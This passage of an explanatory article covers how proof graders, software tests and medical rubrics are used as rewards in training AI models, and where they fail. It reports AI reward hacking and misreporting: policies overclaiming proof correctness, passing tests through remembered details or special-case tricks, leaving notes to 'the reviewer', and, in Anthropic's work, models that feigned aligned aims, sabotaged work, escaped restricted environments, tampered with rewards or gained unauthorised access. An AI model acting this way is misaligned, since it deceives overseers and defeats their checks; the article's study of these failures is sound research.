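Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, to find proofs in Lean. Its design draws on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Most mathematics problems exist only in ordinary language, so the team first needed formal versions. According to a summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, a translator based on Google's Gemini model turned about one million problems into about 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof then learned by searching for proofs of these statements, and Lean checked each attempt.

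The translator succeeded 60% of the time on its first attempt. That rate would be too low for publishing results but should be less of a problem in training. A mistranslated statement is a different theorem, and the policy can still learn from the valid reasoning in a Lean proof of it. If the mistranslation makes the statement false, no proof exists, and the main harm is wasted computing power.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 IMO, including the hardest. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, together solved four, equivalent to a silver medal. AlphaProof took several days of computation, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), whereas contestants get nine hours. Nature Asia (2025) reports that Hubert and colleagues acknowledge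 AlphaProof's limitations on other kinds of difficult problem. Seed-Prover, a newer system, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO with formal proofs.

### How DeepSeek trained a proof grader

DeepSeekMath-V2 writes its proofs in ordinary language, so its developers had to build a grader that could read them. They collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematicians scored a random sample against a short rubric:

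- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof with every step clearly justified.
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or missing details.
- 0 for fatal errors or critical gaps.

A proof that relied on a published result also had to prove that result.

The grader receives the problem, the proof and the rubric, but no reference solution. It describes the flaws it finds and then gives a score. The developers trained the grader with reinforcement learning too. If its output followed the required format, its reward was 1 − |grader's score − expert's score|. For example, if the expert gave a proof 0 and the grader gave it 0.5, the grader's reward was 0.5.

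Because this reward depends only on the score, a grader could give a flawed proof the correct low score, justify it with a flaw that doesn't exist, and still earn full reward. To prevent this, mathematicians also scored the grader's written analyses, checking whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. The developers used these scores to train a second grader, which the paper calls a meta-verifier. They then multiplied the first grader's reward by the score the second gave its analysis, so an analysis with invented flaws earned little even if it scored the proof correctly.

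On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The second grader measured this quality, so some of the rise may come from the first grader learning what the second one accepts. Expert ratings of the same analyses would have shown whether this happened.

### Rewarding the policy for judging its own proof

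The developers then trained a policy to write proofs, using the grader's score as its reward. They noticed that when they asked the policy to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the grader easily found flaws. So they made accurate self-assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score starts from 1 − |policy's score for its proof − grader's score|, and is then multiplied by a quality score for the written self-assessment, using the same standards as the second grader. A response in the wrong format earns nothing. If the written self-assessment gets full marks for quality, the possible rewards are:

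| Grader's score for the proof | Policy claims 1 | Policy claims 0.5 | Policy claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Labelling a failed proof as failed earns a reward of 0.24, and labelling it perfect earns nothing. A correct proof earns much more, so the policy does best by finding and repairing flaws before it submits. The incentive for caution is fairly weak, though. By the figures in the table, if a proof is either perfect or worthless, claiming perfection gives the highest expected reward once the chance that it is perfect exceeds one half. A mathematician would want much more confidence before calling a proof complete.

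### Replacing the human graders

As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder to spot. The grader could miss them in a single reading, and human grading took longer. The developers therefore automated the labelling of new proofs:

1. The grader writes many independent analyses of the same proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the second grader gives several verdicts, and the analysis stands if most of them confirm it.
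3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score stand, the proof receives that score. If no reported flaw stands, the proof receives 1. The developers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

This procedure replaced human grading entirely in the last two rounds of training. It relies on the developers' observations that more analyses are more likely to catch a real flaw and that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one.

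Repeating the analysis helps catch flaws that the grader misses by chance, but helps much less with flaws it misses systematically. If a type of error escapes every analysis, the procedure labels the proof correct and the next grader learns to accept that error. The policy may well miss the same errors as the grader, because it starts each round from the grader's weights. Shao, Luo and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement between the automatic labels and expert judgement, but they give no agreement rate. Even a high rate on a fixed sample would not rule out reward hacking during training.

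### How experts scored the results

Some of DeepSeekMath-V2's results come from its own grader. On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school competition, it beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category, but the final grader decided which proofs were correct, by majority vote over eight of its analyses. The developers had trained the policy to earn high scores from graders of this kind, so the comparison favours it.

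The competition results are stronger evidence because mathematicians scored them. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then took the 64 best proofs and paired each with eight analyses, favouring those that reported flaws, to produce 512 revised proofs. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. The experts assessed the highest-scoring proof:

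| Competition | Problems fully solved | Points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two scores are at gold-medal level. The Putnam score was 118 out of 120. The best human contestant scored 90, though no contestant could write and compare thousands of drafts.

The grader's agreement with the experts is perhaps more important than the medals. The problems that the experts marked as fully solved had proofs that passed all 64 analyses, and on the others the model usually identified the real flaws in its own work. A judge can therefore grade competition proofs well enough to guide training and pick out good answers. But the sample is only 24 problems, and the evidence covers only mathematics that trained markers already know how to grade.

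### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Research problems are harder to grade. OpenAI published attempts at ten of them in February 2026 and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. For ten further results in August, OpenAI staff helped to formalise the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness, according to the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

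On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts generated by an unreleased model, more than anyone could quickly review. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they covered 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the results without them could contain errors.

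OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI as saying that an internal audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that outside experts detected the error behind the withdrawals.

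Independent checking has been patchy. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about proofs without Lean verification. Experts haven't read everything closely, so the count of three withdrawals out of 722 mostly reflects how much checking people have done so far, rather than the error rate.

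### When the Lean proof differs from the paper

A valid Lean proof doesn't show that the argument in the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed polynomial proof and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The model corrected the error in the factorisation without being asked and returned a valid Lean proof. Anyone who took the Lean proof as confirmation of the original argument would have accepted a wrong proof.

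They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI announced this proof in September, with a Lean version. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem requires five, so the Lean result is weaker than the one in the paper. Another estimate has a different bound and a different proof in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

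Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical text into Lean is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program stops. This worst-case result doesn't predict how often translations of ordinary papers will fail. Their examples are better evidence that the problem occurs in practice. The mismatch matters for training only if developers reward prose based on its Lean translation. AlphaProof avoids it because Lean scores the Lean proof directly.

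### What each method asks of experts

With Lean, most of the expert's work comes before training or publication. In Lean's own benchmark for AI systems, each new problem is supposed to get a careful review, and software checks the solutions. The software can then use one correct statement to score any number of rollouts. The expert needs to know Lean as well as the subject, and the benchmark is mostly limited to mathematics that can be stated with the definitions already in Lean's main library. Lean also gives no credit for a good idea with one step missing, whereas DeepSeek's rubric would give it 0.5.

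A trained judge needs less preparation for each problem because it works from the problem as stated in ordinary language and needs no reference solution. Experts instead grade examples of proofs and of the judge's analyses. However, the judge can make a new mistake on any rollout, and the policy being trained may learn to produce proofs that the judge grades incorrectly. So the more training relies on a judge, the more experts need to check its verdicts, even after automatic labels have replaced their routine grading.

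For research-level proofs, a judge's verdict may be unusable without an expert. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, labelled at least one of the prominent October results "a serious hallucination". The judge may have caught a real error or rejected a correct proof, and the verdict alone doesn't show which. A Lean proof of the right statement would establish that the theorem is true, but it would not make the manuscript readable. The same article describes a mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

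## Software repair graded by tests

Lean checks that a proof holds in every case the theorem covers. Software tests are weaker because they run a program on particular inputs and compare the results with what a programmer expected. A program can pass them all and still fail on an input nobody tried. But programmers routinely write tests, so developers of coding models can build training tasks from the history of existing projects.

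### From a past bug to a training task

People who find a bug in an open-source project usually describe it in an *issue*. A programmer then submits a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code that often includes new tests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. To make a task out of this, a builder restores the code as it was before the fix and gives the policy the issue as its instruction. The builder also runs the tests twice, once on the old code and once on the code with the human fix. If the bug is that a function for averaging numbers crashes on an empty list, the results might look like this:

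| Test | Old code | With the human fix | Use in grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of an empty list | Fails | Passes | Fail-to-pass |
| Average of 2, 4 and 6 | Passes | Passes | Pass-to-pass |
| Download a file from a server that has closed | Fails | Fails | None |

The *fail-to-pass* tests check that the policy has fixed the bug, and the *pass-to-pass* tests check that it has not broken anything else. In SWE-bench, both sets are hidden from the policy, and its fix counts only if every test in both passes. This reward is verifiable because scoring takes no judgement, although the programmer used judgement in choosing what to test and had one particular fix in mind.

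### How GLM-5's developers automated the work

The laborious part is getting an old project to run. Each one needs particular versions of other software, its own build command and its own way of running tests. The Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University automated most of this for GLM-5, a language model released in February 2026. *GLM-5* (2026) describes the process:

1. The developers collect issues and the pull requests that resolved them. Fixed rules and a language model filter out poorly written issues.
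2. They sort the tasks into types, such as bug fixes and new features, and add any requirements that the policy needs to know for its solution to fit the tests.
3. Software works out how to install the project, builds a working environment and generates the commands that run the tests.
4. A language model writes code that reads the test output, whose format varies between programming languages, and extracts the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests.

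The third step builds on a framework in which several AI agents share the work. *RepoLaunch* (2026) explains that a project that runs once is not yet usable for training, because the policy will edit the code. The agents therefore also produce a command that rebuilds the project after each edit.

The result was more than 10,000 environments from thousands of repositories in nine programming languages, including Python, Java, Go and Ruby. People had written the hardest parts, namely the issue, the original fix and the tests, years earlier for another purpose. The process confirms that the tests fail on the old code and pass with the human fix. It does not show whether a different correct fix would pass or a bad one would fail, so an unknown share of the environments have tests that are unfair or too lenient. The second step is meant to catch some of the unfair tests, which depends on noticing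 requirements that are missing from the issue.

Environments can also crash during training, causing rollouts to fail for reasons unrelated to the policy. The GLM-5 team records the reason for each failure and excludes rollouts that failed because the environment crashed. If more than half of a group remains, the team repeats valid rollouts to replace the excluded ones. Otherwise, it drops the whole group.

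### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

Benchmarks give the clearest evidence of how often tests are wrong, because outsiders can inspect them. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the flawed problems from SWE-bench. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The company abandoned this benchmark in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of 138 problems OpenAI examined had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

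This rate covers only the 138 problems that OpenAI chose because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 independent runs. Unfair tests should be more common among these problems than among the other 362, because an unfair test can make a model fail. The rate corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so the true share of problems with unfair tests is at least that high if the reviewers were right. The selection also left out most problems with the opposite error, where a test is so lenient that bad fixes pass, because models tend to solve those problems consistently.

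At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 35.5% of the 138 had tests that were too narrow, because they enforced details of the original fix that a correct solution need not share. In one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions. A policy that solves the problem with a differently named function therefore fails before any test runs. Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide and checked for things the description did not ask for. For example, one pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

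In training, tasks like these would mostly waste computing power, because a group in which every rollout fails has no effect on the update. They do harm when the policy can pass without solving the problem. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly call for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of Django, the web framework in question. Rewarding this in training would reinforce remembering the project's history over reading its code.

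OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports on an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents investigated these by running the tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. This estimate covers the whole public set, so it is closer to a true rate than the 59.4%, although neither group of reviewers looked at tasks that the filter had not flagged.

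This time the audit also covered tests that are too lenient. The engineers chose low coverage, which lets incomplete fixes pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, while the agents chose it in only 4.1%. Lenient tests are probably harder to spot, because nothing visibly goes wrong when a bad fix passes. The best pass rate on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least 10 percentage points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks, which models passed because the tests were lenient or because they guessed what the tests required.

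Both benchmarks had more scrutiny than a training set of 10,000 automatically built tasks is likely to get. OpenAI traces the problem to the source material. Programmers write issues and tests for colleagues who can ask questions, and they write the tests to check one specific change.

### Whether maintainers would merge the fixes

A project's maintainers may also reject a fix that passes all the tests. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 fixes written by AI models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix. METR concludes in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that they would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

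METR adjusted its results because maintainers disagree with one another. It mixed 47 human fixes that the projects had merged with the models' fixes, and the reviewers accepted only 68% of the human ones. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests after this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it.

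Some of the refused fixes did not solve the problem or broke other code, which the tests should have caught. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and training on tests of behaviour cannot discourage either fault. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker in code quality than the Claude models. Test results alone would not have shown this difference.

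METR assumed that the tests never reject a fix that maintainers would accept, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. When METR checked 31 failed fixes across 27 issues, it found that the tests had rejected valid fixes for only one issue. But with so few issues, the true rate could be almost a fifth. A fix that fails an unfair test may also deserve rejection for another reason. And METR's issues came from three projects, whereas OpenAI had picked problems that its model found difficult.

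The comparison is a little unfair to the models because they had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The most recent model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may do better. It would be hard to replace the tests with maintainers' judgement, since maintainers rejected almost a third of the fixes their own projects had merged.

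### How grader errors affect training

The formula for answer checkers in mathematics also applies to tests. If the tests pass a bad fix with probability *a* and fail a good one with probability *b*, good fixes score 1 − *a* − *b* higher than bad ones on average.

If the policy makes 400 attempts at a task and 100 of the fixes are good, then with *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.20 the tests pass 80 of the good fixes and 15 of the 300 bad ones. The gap between the average scores of good and bad fixes shrinks from 1 to 0.75. GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation, which hardly changes, from 0.433 to 0.426. The average difference in advantage between a good fix and a bad one therefore falls by about a quarter, from 2.31 to 1.76, so the policy still learns to prefer good fixes, but more slowly.

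The same error rates are more harmful on a hard task. If only 8 of the 400 fixes are good, the tests will on average pass 6.4 good fixes and 19.6 bad ones, so three quarters of the fixes that earn the reward are wrong. This may help explain a finding in Gupta and Joshi's survey that false positives do more harm than false negatives when 1 − *a* − *b* is the same.

So far the errors have been random, and any bad fix has had a 5% chance of passing. Now suppose all 15 false positives in the first example use one trick, such as a special case for the exact input in the test. The error rates don't change, but the trick passes every time, while a good fix passes only 80% of the time.

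A simplified form of training shows where this leads. In each round, it throws away the rollouts that failed and makes each kind of behaviour as common in the next round as it was among the rollouts that passed. (GRPO moves in much smaller steps and also makes failed attempts less likely.) The table gives the percentage of rollouts that are good fixes:

| Round | Random errors | Trick always passes, no good fix fails | Trick always passes, 20% of good fixes fail |
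|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 84 | 87 | 84 |
| 2 | 99 | 87 | 81 |
| 5 | over 99.9 | 87 | 69 |
| 10 | over 99.9 | 87 | 42 |
| 20 | over 99.9 | 87 | 7 |

Perfect tests would have brought the figure to 100% after one round, so random errors only delay progress. When the trick and a good fix receive the same reward, training does not favor either, and progress stops at 87%. When the tests also fail some good fixes, the trick receives more reward than real attempts at a fix and eventually replaces them. The first round looks the same as it does with random errors, so a developer who measured only the overall error rate and early progress would have no warning.

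### Experiments with wrong rewards

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes controlled training experiments with graders that consistently gave the wrong reward to outputs with a certain property. Depending on the type of error, training took longer, plateaued or collapsed. In the studies Gupta and Joshi reviewed, plateaus and collapses came from false positives that the policy could exploit, while systematic errors that the policy could not trigger did limited or gradual damage.

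The most detailed evidence on random errors in grading code comes from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B, a small Alibaba model, on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, and corrupted the test results. In their main experiment, they swapped all passes and failures for a whole group of rollouts with probability *p*. Both *a* and *b* therefore equal *p*, and the formula predicts a gap of 1 − 2*p*.

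The group from the first section, where two of eight attempts pass, shows why. The successes normally get an advantage of +1.73 and the failures −0.58. Reversing the scores turns these into −1.73 and +0.58. If this happens 20% of the time, the averages are +1.04 and −0.35, which are 60% of the original values and have the same signs.

Performance fell less than a 40% loss of signal might suggest. The researchers scored the trained models on 90 other problems using the correct tests. With 20% of the groups reversed, the average score was within one percentage point of the 89% that models reached with correct rewards. With 30% reversed, it was about two points lower, and with 40% reversed, it dropped substantially. The researchers warn that these differences are uncertain, and their confidence interval for 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points.

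The final score also depended on how the errors were distributed. At an error rate of 10%, reversing whole groups gave a score of 88.3%, close to the 88.4% for correct rewards. Reversing individual rollouts gave 86.3%, and reversing individual test results gave 85.2%. When errors affect whole groups, the comparison between rollouts in each group is either intact or fully reversed. Errors in individual rollouts mix up the ranking within a group, so some bad attempts rank above good ones. Most of these results come from one or two training runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

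Plesner and colleagues also show why *a* and *b* don't fully describe a grader. Suppose one random draw decides whether all the bad attempts in a group pass, and another decides whether all the good ones fail. With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.20, the good attempts score higher than the bad ones in 76% of groups and lower in 1%. In the other 23%, every attempt gets the same score, so the group contributes nothing. The average signal is 0.76 − 0.01 = 0.75 of the original, as the formula predicts. Reversing the scores of whole groups with probability *p* = 0.125 gives the same average, but then 12.5% of groups push the policy in the wrong direction.

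Flawed tests in a repository may still do harm. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the policy met a problem, so no wrong behaviour could earn rewards reliably. But the test that requires `get_annotation` is wrong in the same way every time, as is a test that misses a particular bug, so these errors count as systematic.

In another experiment, closer to this case, they replaced the tests with a language model that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the policy peaked at 87.1%, close to the 90% peak with real tests. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, it peaked early at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results, but the 4-billion-parameter judge was wrong more often when it accepted a result. This looks like reward hacking, although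 the researchers trained only once with each judge and did not identify a particular trick.

A policy can exploit an error only after finding it. In the simplified training above, the trick overtakes good fixes after nine rounds. If only one rollout in 100,000 used the trick at the start, this would take 46 rounds, and in a real run the policy might never try it. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with graders that a policy could cheat in 26 ways. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters were very slow to learn to cheat, if they learned at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for ways to do so. Many of the apparent cheats were genuine attempts with bugs that weak tests had missed.

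The tendency to cheat varied between models. EleutherAI trained several models to imitate examples of 13 of 26 kinds of cheating, then tested them on the other 13. When asked to cheat, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded on about 35% of the problems. Without being asked, GPT-OSS cheated on about 25% and Qwen3 on fewer than 5%. A grader that seems safe with one model may therefore fail with another that is no better at finding the grader's flaws but more inclined to exploit them.

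### What else models learn from cheating

Cheating may also change how a model behaves outside its coding tasks. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it in some of the company's real coding environments, where those methods worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in situations unrelated to the coding tasks. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged work.

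Three remedies helped. The most direct was to prevent the cheating, for example by repairing the graders. Another was to make safety training more varied, covering more than ordinary conversation. The third, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. This seems to stop the model from connecting cheating with wider misconduct. But it doesn't improve the grader, so the model can still earn rewards for code that doesn't work.

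Graders are hard to repair at scale. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them. In February it had discarded three days of training on the model Claude Mythos Preview, which had started leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs. Automated checks alone did not solve the problem, because human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

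A separate pause followed in the summer. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. It then paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a monitor to detect and block escape attempts. By the end of August most training had resumed, but some environments still needed human review.

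Anthropic suspected that flawed training environments had contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a large model on 80 of its real environments that it knew to be exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The effect was narrower than in the 2025 study. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a more detailed account of the experiment, reports that the model appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader and no reward for misconduct, and that there was no evidence it sabotaged research.

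The experiment shows that heavy exposure to exploitable environments can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that such environments caused the July incidents. Later evidence makes that link less certain. One problem in the incidents was the models' tendency to explain away signs that they were attacking real systems. In a follow-up assessment, Anthropic looked for the source of this tendency and found no single cause in training. The tendency appeared in some training rollouts but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it.

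## Medical answers graded against rubrics

Most medical advice can't be checked by running tests, as software can. A chatbot asked about chest pain could give many acceptable answers, and the quality of each depends on its facts, its warnings and whether the person can follow it. Doctors can write rubrics for a judge model to apply, since they can't grade every rollout themselves.

### HealthBench

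The best-known medical rubrics belong to HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in May 2025. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), 262 physicians practising in 60 countries helped build it. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations, each with its own physician-written rubric. Each conversation ends with a user's question, which the model under test answers. The rubrics have 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation, and TechRound reports that each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty.

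Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a scoring formula that adds the points for the criteria a response meets, subtracts any penalties, and divides the result by the total positive points available. Suppose a rubric offers 10, 6 and 4 points for three pieces of advice and deducts 8 for a dangerous recommendation. A response that gives the first two pieces and also makes the dangerous recommendation scores (10 + 6 − 8) ÷ 20 = 0.4. The choice of formula can change the score a lot. When Mahmoud and colleagues counted each avoided penalty as a success, the score for the same responses from one small model rose from 0.21 to 0.47.

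OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checks which criteria a response meets. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI found that the model's grades matched doctors' grades about as often as doctors agreed with one another. That level of agreement is good enough for comparing finished models. Training is a harder test because the policy learns to exploit the judge's errors, as happened with the answer checker that accepted a single "{".

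### Turning a rubric into a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics of this kind to train a model. They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, and Gunjal and colleagues presented the paper at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026. One version of their reward is a weighted average:

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

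An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. A "pitfall" criterion has a weight of 0.9, which the response earns by avoiding a common mistake. If a rubric has one criterion of each type, the weights add up to 2.9. A response that misses only the essential criterion scores 1.9 ÷ 2.9, or about 0.66.

This conflicts with the meaning of "essential". Gunjal and colleagues told the model that wrote their medical rubrics that a response without an essential item is invalid. Yet a response that meets the essential and important criteria but misses the other two earns 1.7 ÷ 2.9, or about 0.59. If it appears in the same group as the response that misses the essential criterion, GRPO gives the invalid response the higher advantage. Setting the reward to zero whenever an essential criterion fails would prevent this, but on hard questions every attempt in many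 groups would then score zero, and the policy would learn nothing from those groups.

In one of the paper's examples, a 65-kilogram man has severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. A standard formula gives a dose of 780 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3.

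Suppose a response does the calculation correctly, uses the patient's data and then advises giving the full 780, five times the recommended dose, without any warning. A strict judge would credit only the formula and the patient data, for a reward of 1.7 ÷ 5.3, or 0.32. The response partly meets two other criteria. One requires the steps of the calculation followed by the safer dose, and the other requires a diagnosis of severe acidosis that needs cautious treatment. A judge that accepts half of each would raise the reward to 0.51.

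In the alternative version, the judge reads the whole rubric, with each criterion labelled as essential, important and so on, and gives the response a single score from 1 to 10, which the training system rescales to between 0 and 1. The judge can then treat a missing essential item as disqualifying, and nobody has to choose numerical weights. But the developer can no longer see how each criterion contributed to the score. This version did best overall in the paper's experiments, although Gunjal and colleagues leave the choice to the developer.

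### Whether physicians need to write the rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per question and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. Their most useful experiment compared different sources for the score. They held back 1,000 HealthBench conversations for testing and trained on about 3,500 of the others. In all three rubric conditions, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score:

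| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, with no reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Judge scores the response from 1 to 10 with no further guidance | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the response with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
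| Judge uses the physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Most of the improvement over a plain score came from giving the judge something specific to check. A rubric that a model wrote without expert help added 8.1 percentage points, about as much as a reference answer did. Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric method scored 0.3 points higher than the reference answer. They write that it "significantly" surpassed the reference answer, but the table has no error bars.

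Expert knowledge seems to have helped too, since the score rose from 32.0% to 35.9% when the model that wrote the rubrics could see a reference answer. But it didn't matter much whether the experts supplied an answer or a rubric. Training with physicians' rubrics gave a score 1.1 points lower, even though physicians also wrote the test's rubrics, which should have favoured this approach. The difference is probably noise, since what appears to be the same setup as the 35.9% run scored 37.2% elsewhere in the paper.

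The best result also depended on clinicians, who had vetted most of HealthBench's reference answers. It may have taken less of their time than writing rubrics would, because one answer is quicker to write than ten criteria with points attached. A stronger model can also supply some of the knowledge. Without a reference answer, rubrics written by GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, and those written by o3-mini, which also wrote the rubrics for the 35.9% run, led to 32.4%. Even rubrics written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, no larger than the policy, led to 31.9%.

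The finer details of the rubrics had little measurable effect. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, but removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls didn't help because a model has trouble predicting which mistakes will matter, which often takes human expertise. The wording may also have contributed. They say they phrase pitfalls positively, but the one in the bicarbonate example begins "Does not mention the risks", and a judge that took this literally would reward a response for omitting the warning.

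These results all come from one small policy, and the models that wrote the best rubrics were much stronger. A rubric by GPT-4o can teach a 7-billion-parameter model medicine that GPT-4o already knows. Developers of the strongest models have no stronger model to write rubrics for them, so they may benefit more from physician-written rubrics than this experiment suggests. The policy also belongs to the Qwen family, some of whose models improved at mathematics even with random rewards, and the experiment had no random-reward control. A little evidence comes from another family. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues trained a Llama model on rubrics drawn from technical documents, and it improved on four reasoning benchmarks unrelated to those documents.

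In the paper's main comparison, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and scored the results. Training with rubrics beat training with the plain score by up to 31% in relative terms, but some of that gain could come from the policy learning which answers GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

### Checking the grader against a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, tested how much of such a gain is real. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version already tuned to follow instructions, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection generated by models. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader and another used GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model, as a strong one, with all other settings identical.

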